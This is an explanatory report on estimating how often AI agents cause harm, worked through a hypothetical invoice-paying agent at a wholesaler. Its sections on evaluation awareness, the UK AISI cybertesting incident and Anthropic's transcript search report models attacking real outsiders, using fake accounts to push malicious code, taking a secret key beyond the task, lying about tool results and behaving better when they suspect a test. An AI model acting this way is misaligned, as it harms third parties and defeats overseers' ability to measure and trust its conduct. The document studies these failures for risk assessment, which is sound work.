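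The researchers prepared 361 starting points, or "seeds", from 66 tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's Operator, they kept only seeds from tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. These were the results with GPT-5 revising the instructions:

| Agent | Seeds that led to harm, operating-system tasks | Seeds that led to harm, tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
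| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (random sample of 120 seeds) | 85.0% | 86.7% |

About one in ten Haiku seeds led to harm that the automatic evaluator rated high or critical. The evaluator was fairly reliable. Human reviewers agreed with 79.5% of the "harmful" labels they checked and with 98% of a sample of 50 "harmless" labels.

These percentages show that innocent instructions can lead capable agents to do serious damage. They are not rates per task, because each seed had up to ten chances to succeed and the researchers had selected the seeds for their potential to cause harm. Most of the successful cases, between 69% and 86%, needed at least one revision. The original wordings may still have been unsafe, since a task that causes harm 10% of the time has a 59% chance of causing none in five runs.

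To estimate a frequency from such a result, Marlow would have to know how often its staff write instructions like these. If one task in 10,000 had such an instruction and half of those tasks led to harm, there would be 10 harmful tasks a year. If it were one in 100, there would be 1,000. AutoElicit provides some evidence about how often such instructions lead to harm, but none about how common they are. Plain mistakes, such as clicking "delete" instead of "save" or misreading an account number, could cost Marlow just as much, but AutoElicit leaves them out because the researchers wanted cases in which the agent worked towards the harmful result.

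The researchers also tried 117 confirmed wordings on seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the wordings led to harm at least once. Marlow could therefore keep a file of instructions that have caused trouble and rerun them whenever its supplier replaces the model. If none caused harm, Marlow could be more confident about those instructions, but it could not use the rule of three to bound the rate of harm in ordinary use.

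### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

A test can provide more information than whether the agent passed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent might handle the same email without trouble 999 times and make a wrong payment the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each input will produce the unwanted behavior, which it calls the elicitation probability. Some inputs are much riskier than others, and a larger collection will tend to include worse ones. The paper finds that the risk from the worst inputs grows with the size of the collection, and regularly enough to forecast it for collections much larger than the test.

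They convert each probability *p* to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores. To these they fit a straight line:

ln(share of inputs with a score above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer inputs. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century. In an invented example, Marlow measures the first two rows of this table and forecasts the others:

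| Emails at least this risky | Chance of a wrong payment each time the agent handles one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |

Marlow should then expect about two of its 200,000 emails a year to carry a risk of 2.1% or more, although it has never tested one that risky.

Jones, Tong and colleagues tested their method mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did so 72% of the time. Their forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output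 in a whole deployment were off by a factor of about 20 on average with 1,000 test queries. That could be accurate enough for Marlow to judge whether a problem deserves attention, but it is too imprecise for setting an insurance premium.

The method assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution. Fraudsters who adapt their emails to the agent would break that assumption, as would a new group of suppliers with different invoices. The line also depends on only ten points, so one unusual email can tilt it. The researchers tested forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set. Marlow's forecast from 3,000 tests to 200,000 tasks is well within that range.

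Measuring the probabilities would be harder for Marlow. In most of their experiments, the researchers calculated the chance of one specific text, which takes a single pass through the model. That method doesn't work for an agent that reads records and uses tools over many steps, so Marlow might have to rerun an email thousands of times to measure a risk of 0.1%. The study covered harmful actions, such as a model seeking more power, only through multiple-choice questions about what the model would do.

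### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves in tests as it would in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. If it recognises a share *w* of the tests and never misbehaves in those, the measured failure rate is (1 − *w*) times the rate in the other tests, or half that rate if it recognises half the tests.

Tests can also overestimate how often a model behaves harmfully, because the model may decide that the people and systems it is dealing with are simulated and do something it would not do to real ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, call this simulation awareness. They reserve "evaluation awareness" for recognising that the purpose is to test the model's conduct, which could make the measured rate too low.

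Their investigation followed an incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had given several models a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, deliberately allowing internet access and turning off safeguards against cyber misuse. UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a software project run by a developer who had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for approval. The project never accepted the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

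Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). If the runs were independent, the true rate for this test could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. But the runs repeated a small set of challenges, so they have the same weakness as Marlow's templates. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that some challenges had faulty instructions that barred access to the network needed for the intended solution. The 21% is therefore a poor guide to other work, even other cybersecurity work.

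To study the behaviour more widely, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and read its reasoning to see why it held back in other runs:

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
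| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros may mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack more often where attacking looked easier. If each of the 100 scenarios always produced the same result for a given model, a zero would still leave an upper bound of 3% on that model's attack rate in scenarios of this kind.

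UK AISI and Anthropic both reported on 23 October 2026 that newer Anthropic models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they differ over why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training, which teaches a model to act as people intend, may have contributed. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had traced such incidents to reasoning biased in favour of continuing and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit training, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

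Training and awareness could both have contributed to the improvement, but they have very different implications for someone choosing a model. If training explains the whole improvement, the newer models should also be safer in real use, but if awareness explains it, they might behave much like Mythos 5 when they don't suspect a test. The reasons in the table don't show how much each cause contributed, because a model that suspected a test might also write that an attack was outside its task.

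Other results cast doubt on 0.3% as the rate for Mythos 5.1. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in a different set of simulations, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of Mythos 5.1 runs and roughly 80% of Mythos 5 runs. The newer model did better in both tests, which supports the view that something improved. But its measured rate was about a hundred times higher in these simulations, so Marlow could not use either figure to judge what to expect from an agent that pays invoices.

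The 32% for GPT-6 Astra may be too high, since the model said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described the real people it was targeting as simulated.

They also found that asking a model about its conduct is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour. They recreated the incident with simulated tools and added evidence that the developer was real. Six of the seven models in this experiment often continued the attack, even though they said, when asked separately about the same circumstances, that it would harm real people. Multiple-choice tests of harmful behaviour, like those in the forecasting study, could therefore greatly underestimate its frequency.

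Researchers could compare a model's behaviour in runs where it suspects a test with its behaviour in the rest, but they cannot rely on its written reasoning alone to detect the suspicion. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Anthropic's researchers detected the suspicion in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that for the later Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

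Marlow can estimate how much test recognition might matter. If its agent recognised 43% of the 3,000 tests and behaved perfectly in those, only the other 1,710 would be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The upper bound would rise from 200 wrong payments a year to about 350. If the agent recognised every test, the tests would give no upper bound. Marlow can make recognition less likely by using copies of real emails instead of invented ones from "Test Supplier Ltd". To find out how often the agent suspects a test during real use, it would need records of that use.

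## Forecasting frequency from records of real use

After a few months, Marlow has a record of every email its agent has read and every payment it has made. Staff can count the wrong payments to see how often the current agent makes them. When the supplier offers a newer model, Marlow needs the same figure for an agent that has not yet handled any real invoices.

OpenAI has developed a method called deployment simulation to make such forecasts for the models behind ChatGPT. Its researchers take real conversations with the old model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often that reply is unacceptable. They draw the conversations at random from ordinary use, so the share of unacceptable replies is an estimate of how often the new model would give them once deployed, unlike AutoElicit's success rate.

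### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
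3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and record the share of replies that fail. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

If *K* of *N* replies fail, the recorded forecast is (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). The added ½ keeps the forecast above zero when no failures appear in the sample. Suppose Marlow replays 20,000 old tasks with the new model and finds no wrong payments. Its forecast is 2.5 wrong payments per 100,000 tasks, or five a year, although the upper bound from the rule of three is 30 a year.

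The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI grader checked replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, ranging from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered the main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results.

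### How accurate the forecasts were

A forecast can be useful even if it only shows whether a problem will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing method was to run each model on difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared this method with the simulation on nine kinds of prohibited content across three changes of model. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 54%.

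Those percentages are 12 and 7 out of 13 cases. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. None of the models produced any in response to those prompts, so the prompts could not indicate a direction of change. When the smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

To judge the rates themselves, the researchers divided the larger of the forecast and the actual rate by the smaller. A forecast of half the actual rate and a forecast of double are then both twofold errors. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5. These are six of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, in replies per 100,000:

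| Behaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly. It was badly wrong about calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall sharply, but it rose to 21 times the predicted level.

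Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. The scoring rule gives more weight to common behaviours, so the simulation's large error in predicting fabricated facts cancelled out its success in predicting lies about tools.

Assuming no change gives a forecast that is hard to improve on when rates change little. The simulation was closer to the truth than that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. This favours the simulation for someone who mainly wants warning of a change, but Marlow can't know in advance which rates will change. Marlow could calculate both forecasts and investigate the behaviours for which they differ.

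The simulation's advantage over difficult prompts in estimating rates is also less certain than its record on direction suggests. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce an advantage as large as the one in the March forecasts about 13% of the time. For the April forecasts, the figure was 0.6%, but it rose to 4.7% after the researchers corrected errors they had found after learning the outcome. They therefore advise against treating the final result as confirmation.

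To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, a test in which a perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. Most of the largest errors appeared here too, so changes in how people used ChatGPT could not explain them. With a perfect simulation, the largest forecasting error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the product's software, which they say they have since fixed.

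OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later release, gives median errors of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. However, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use because it had since changed the simulation. Marlow should keep a working copy of the graders and software behind each forecast, or it may not be able to carry out the fifth step.

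Suppose the replay gives Marlow a forecast of 10 wrong payments per 100,000 tasks. At 200,000 tasks a year, that is 20 wrong payments a year. If the forecast could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the actual number could be anywhere from 4 to 100. If each one cost $500, the annual cost would be between $2,000 and $50,000, which Marlow could accept without knowing more. If each one cost $50,000, the annual cost would be between $200,000 and $5 million, and Marlow could not tell from the forecast whether it could afford the agent.

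A small sample widens the range further. Two wrong payments in 20,000 replayed tasks also give a rate of 10 per 100,000, but because of chance alone, that result is compatible with anything from about 2 to 72 wrong payments a year. With 20 wrong payments in 200,000 tasks, the range due to chance narrows to between 12 and 31 a year.

The forecast also depends on the unit counted. OpenAI counts bad replies, while Marlow counts tasks. If each task involved five replies and each reply carried a risk of 10 in 100,000, Marlow should expect about 100 events a year instead of 20.

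### Whether the model can tell

A replayed conversation looks like real use because everything before the last message comes from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations. GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

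These figures measure what a model can detect when asked, but not how often the possibility of a test comes up in its reasoning while it works. To estimate that, the researchers searched the models' written reasoning. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was undergoing an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in between 1.2% and 26.8% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests. Its rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real ones.

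Newer models may be more likely to recognize a simulation as a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which the model worked on past coding tasks from inside the company. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Several models had produced those records, so Astra's own rate in real work might also be higher than 0.76%. OpenAI puts more weight on a comparison in which another model saw the simulated and real versions of a task side by side. That model mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, and a rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

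That comparison suggests the simulation is realistic, but it doesn't measure whether Astra itself suspected a test. A model can suspect a test without writing it down, as Mythos Preview did. Marlow should still check the new model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, both in the replay and in the first weeks of real use.

### Rebuilding the tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and the systems those tools connect to have usually changed since the original task. Suppose Marlow replays an invoice from March using today's supplier database. The database lists the invoice as paid, so the new model correctly declines to pay it, and Marlow can't tell what the model would have done in March. If Marlow instead resets the invoice to "unpaid" but leaves the bank connection on, the replay may cause real harm by paying the supplier a second time.

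OpenAI's solution is to have another AI model play the part of the tools. When the agent sends a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. Williams and colleagues tested the idea on about 120,000 records of OpenAI's employees using its coding agent, Codex. They gave the simulator four aids:

- the original record, so that the same command could get the same response;
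- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands safely;
- a database of past commands and responses from other tasks;
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything.

A judging model was then given a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four aids, which is close to chance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks in this setting, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the original records.

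The test has two weaknesses. GPT-5.4 acted as both simulator and judge, so the judge may have missed mistakes that another model would notice. The simulator can also give a realistic response that is wrong. "Payment accepted" and "payment refused: duplicate invoice" both look like genuine messages from a bank, but only the first leads to a loss. Marlow would do better to build a dummy bank that follows the real bank's rules, and to restore the supplier database to its state on the day of each email.

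OpenAI has used the method to compare models before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports that it found increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. For Astra, OpenAI ran 54,218 past coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one of the flagged Astra runs, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

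Allowing only for chance, Astra's count is compatible with a rate between about 0.04% and 0.09%. Both models ran the same tasks, so easier work doesn't explain Astra's lower total. But a lower total can hide an increase in one kind of harm, and Astra's runs had more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials. For a company with an online bank account, those searches matter more than overstated confidence. OpenAI treats the results as a signal about its own internal use and warns against reading them as a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

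### What a replay misses

Old records contain only the situations the old agent faced. If Marlow gives the new agent permission to grant refunds, no task from last quarter will show how it uses that permission. Staff may also trust a better model with harder work, such as settling disputes with suppliers. The study's good results come from a series of similar models in one product, and Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

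Even without such a change, use varies over time. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within a single model's release than between one model and the next. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations, although the product's instructions also changed during the same period, which makes the cause of the variation hard to isolate. For Marlow, recent emails would reflect its current suppliers, but a sample from a quiet month could miss the year-end rush.

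Rare events are harder to forecast. OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Marlow's $5 million fraud is equally rare, since a 2% chance a year over 200,000 tasks a year is once in ten million tasks, so a replay cannot substitute for the separate tests with forged emails.

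The search for unlisted misbehaviour has a similar limit. It found no new kind in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers conclude that no unlisted kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming that their search never misses a kind that appears at least ten times. Their evidence for that assumption is slight. The search would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but that behaviour was fairly common. At Marlow, a rate of 0.003% would allow six events a year of an unlisted kind.

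The graders measure misbehaviour, but Marlow also needs to know about losses. Suppose 20 replayed tasks a year end in a payment to the wrong account. If the bank rejects ten because the name and number do not match, and the recipients return six of the others, Marlow loses money four times a year. To estimate losses from misbehaviour in this way, the company needs records of what happened after each payment, which a simulation of the agent's behaviour does not supply. The loss from a lie about completed work is harder to estimate, because the lie may cost nothing or may hide an unpaid invoice for months.

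Graders also make mistakes, and even a small error rate can greatly distort the forecast when the behaviour is rare. If a grader catches all 20 wrong payments but also flags one in 1,000 of the other tasks, Marlow will have about 220 flags a year, 200 of them false, and the forecast will be eleven times the true rate. The flagged cases are few enough to check by hand, so Marlow should have a clerk do this before using the rate.

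An outsider, such as an insurer, may have no access to a company's records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were within a factor of about three on average for recent models. But for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, including lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others.

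OpenAI's published rates can't replace Marlow's own figures either, because the main study excluded business accounts, API use, and conversations with attached files. An invoice agent probably falls under all three exclusions.

### What old logs show about a changed agent

Sometimes Marlow keeps the same model but changes something around it. For example, the company might add a check that gives each of the agent's actions a risk score and steps in when the score is too high. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out which part of such a check's effect can be determined from the old log before the check is used.

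They go through each recorded task and apply the new check to the recorded actions until it would first have made a difference. There are three possible results:

- The check would never have stepped in. The task would have gone as recorded, so the log settles it.
- The check would have ended the task. Any harm before that point stays and any harm after it disappears. Marlow must state what an unfinished task costs, because the log contains none.
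- The check would have refused one action and let the agent try something else. The log cannot show what the agent would have done next, so the outcome is open.

Let *q*₀ be the share of tasks that the log shows would still end in harm, *m* the share whose outcome is open, and *p* the probability of harm in an open task. The rate of harm after the change is:

*q* = *q*₀ + *mp*

Since *p* can be anything from 0 to 1, the log alone shows only that *q* is between *q*₀ and *q*₀ + *m*. Suppose Marlow goes through 10,000 old tasks and finds that five would still end in a wrong payment and 200 are open. The rate could be from 0.05% to 2.05%, or 100 to 4,100 wrong payments a year. Marlow can rerun only the 200 open tasks, starting from the moment of the refusal. If two of them end in a wrong payment, the estimate becomes 0.07%, or 140 a year.

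Zhao and colleagues tried this with agents that carried out command-line tasks in an isolated computer environment. They counted any violation of a written policy as harm. From one log of 7,200 runs, they forecast the effect of two checks that refuse risky actions and let the agent try again, then compared the forecasts with live runs:

| | Harm rate from the log alone | Forecast with reruns | Live result |
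|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Second check | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

They had decided beforehand to approve a check only if the harm rate was at most 25% and the agent still completed at least 37% of its tasks. They could not decide on either check from the log alone. With the reruns, they rejected the first check and approved the second, the same decisions they would have made from the live results. With the log already available, the reruns took about half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably.

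The reruns depend on saved copies of the system as it was just before each refusal. In another experiment, a second agent took over work that a first agent had begun. Tests of the second agent in a clean workspace gave a harm rate of 17.8%, compared with a live rate of 11.5%. Tests that started from the saved handover came within half a percentage point of the live rate. Marlow would therefore need copies of its supplier records as they stood during each task.

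The log must also record when each harm occurred. If the new check would have ended a ten-step task at step five, it would have prevented a wrong payment made at step seven but not one made at step three. A log that records only "wrong payment: yes" doesn't distinguish these cases, and more entries of the same kind would not help. When the log included the timing, Zhao and colleagues could show from 300 runs, with 95% confidence, that a check that ends tasks would keep the harm rate below 6.4%. Without the timing, the lowest limit they could support was 15.9%.

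This reasoning assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not know about the check. When the researchers told an agent about it, the agent abandoned tasks more often than one would predict from the old log. The experiments also used fairly small models from one family, and the harm rates were far higher than Marlow would tolerate, so the method is more useful to the company than the percentages are.

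Replaying old logs with a new model fails almost completely. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the recorded inputs from 99 runs, it reproduced none of the runs from start to finish, although the original model reproduced them all. If Marlow's supplier replaces the model, Marlow has to run the new one on its old tasks and grade what it does. It should keep the old estimate only for comparison.

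### Updating the estimate during use

Marlow could also revise its estimate continuously, instead of waiting for a planned change. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a statistical model that does this. The model predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and uses the difference to revise ratings of the risk from the system's data, hardware and model. The paper defines risk as expected harm, but its method observes neither the size of the harm nor its probability, so someone still has to work out how many wrong payments or dollars a given rating represents. The basic version also leaves out external tools and human oversight, where much of Marlow's risk lies.

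Counting errors in real use can help narrow a forecast. Marlow forecast 20 wrong payments a year, with a range of 4 to 100. The chance that the new agent makes none in its first month is about 72% if the true rate is 4 a year, 19% if it is 20, and one in 4,000 if it is 100. A month with no wrong payments would therefore almost rule out the top of the range but do little to distinguish 4 from 20. Marlow should wait for the suppliers' statements before concluding that there were none, because a payment to the wrong account looks like any other in its own books until the supplier asks about the missing money.

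## Estimating frequency from incidents and insurance claims

Marlow can learn little about the rare $5 million fraud from its own records, but a thousand companies with the same 2% chance would have about 20 such frauds a year. If somebody collected records of those frauds, Marlow could base its estimate on real events. Incident databases, AI developers' disclosures and insurers' claims files contain some records of this kind, but with large gaps.

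### From a list of incidents to a rate

An analyst needs four things to turn a list of incidents into a rate: a count, the exposure behind it, a definition of an incident, and the chance that an incident gets onto the list. If *K* is the number of incidents listed, *E* the exposure and *d* the chance of detection and reporting, then:

rate = *K* / (*d* × *E*)

Suppose a trade association hears of 12 frauds in a year against wholesalers that use payment agents. If 1,000 wholesalers use such agents and half of the victims report the fraud, there were about 24 frauds, or 2.4 per 100 companies. But the association may not know how many wholesalers use the agents or what share of victims report. The rate would be about 0.5 per 100 if there were 5,000 users and half the victims reported, but 24 per 100 if there were 500 users and one victim in ten reported. These 12 reports are compatible with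 rates that differ by a factor of 50, even before allowing for chance.

The definition of an incident matters just as much. The association has to decide whether to count a fraud that the bank reversed, or a forged email that fooled the agent but not the clerk. If some members report these near misses and others don't, it is unclear which kinds of events the total of 12 includes.

Large losses are also more likely than small ones to become public, which inflates the list's average loss. Suppose there were 100 losses of $5,000, of which 2% became public, and five losses of $5 million, of which 80% did. The list would contain two small losses and four large ones, with an average of about $3.3 million. The true average would be about $243,000.

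### Public databases and press reports

The AI Incident Database, built mainly from press reports, counts incidents but has no exposure figure. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) reports that the database logged 101 incidents from August to October 2025, and the database added 148 from May to July 2026. The second count is 47% higher, but the editors work through a backlog, so they may add an incident months after it happened. Atherton notes that some of the 2025 incidents surfaced late. The editors also revise older records.

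Reports of AI incidents rose by 50% over a year, according to Booth (2026) in *TIME*. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) attributes the surge in recent years to wider use of AI. If use had doubled while reports rose by 50%, reports per use would have fallen by a quarter.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses the number of news stories about AI as its denominator. Media coverage of incidents has grown while falling as a share of all AI news. A rush of articles about new models would lower that share without making any agent safer. The monitor's definition is also broad. One entry, *AI-Powered Editing Tools Drive Surge in Insurance Fraud in the US* (2026), covers a study in which 36% of US consumers said they were willing to alter images or documents for an insurance claim. This finding is about willingness, so it is hard to include in a count of events.

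Detection is probably the weakest part. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found that AI developers and users reported too few of them. Journalists are unlikely to hear that a wholesaler paid the wrong supplier, and neither company has much reason to tell them.

Fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from sharing information about incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring agents, argues that companies and their insurers sometimes turn to lawyers before safety engineers after an incident. They then keep investigators' findings private because the findings could be evidence of negligence. The report says this has happened in cyber insurance and that there is no reason to think AI would be different. It proposes a government-run database that accepts anonymous reports.

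### What reporting laws add

New laws improve the count of the most serious incidents. Under California's SB 53, developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised yearly summaries. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

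These rules define a reportable incident and penalise developers who fail to report one, which no voluntary database can do. But developers do not have to report how many tasks their models performed, so the data still lack a measure of exposure. The definitions are also narrow. In California, the category for models that escape their developer's control covers only cases that cause death or bodily injury, and Marlow's $5 million fraud would not qualify. The reporting deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, which can be long after it happened.

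### Anthropic's search of its own records

A developer can avoid some of these problems by searching its own records, because it knows how many records it has searched. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

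That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August, while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, and discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January. They then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from non-cyber tests, training environments and subagents (copies of the model that handle part of a task). A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. In its September account, Anthropic reports that the wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

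The rates depend on which search and which unit one uses:

| Search | Unit | Number found | Transcripts searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Incidents | 3 | 141,000 | 2.1 per 100,000 |
| First | Test runs involved | 6 | 141,000 | 4.3 per 100,000 |
| Wide | Incidents | 4 | 481 million | 8.3 per billion |
| Wide | Test runs involved | 7 | 481 million | 14.6 per billion |

There are more runs than incidents because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs of one test. Three incidents are compatible with a rate between 0.4 and 6.2 per 100,000, and four incidents with a rate between 2 and 21 per billion. These ranges account only for chance.

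The rate of 2 per 100,000 is about 2,600 times the rate of 8 per billion, although they describe almost the same events. The higher rate measures how often Claude broke into a real system during a cybersecurity test in which it might have had internet access. Someone planning 50,000 more tests with the same models and faulty setup should expect about one such incident. The lower rate measures how common these incidents were across a large, mixed collection of records, most of which involved no instruction to attack anything and so gave Claude little occasion to do so. If Anthropic doubled its cybersecurity tests and left everything else alone, the lower rate would rise even if Claude behaved as before.

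Both figures come from evaluation and training records, so they do not measure how often this happens to customers. In the four incidents, the models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. This argument is reasonable, but the search did not test it.

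Even the higher rate is an average across very different conditions. The same outside partner built all four tests, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. The rate must have been higher among tests with a working internet connection. In the UK AISI's tests, which deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs.

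The rate from the first search also needs a correction that nobody outside Anthropic can make. The transcripts that the search missed add one incident to the count and an unknown number of transcripts to the total. If it missed 10,000 transcripts, the rate would rise to 2.6 incidents per 100,000 transcripts. The rate would stay the same only if it missed about 47,000.

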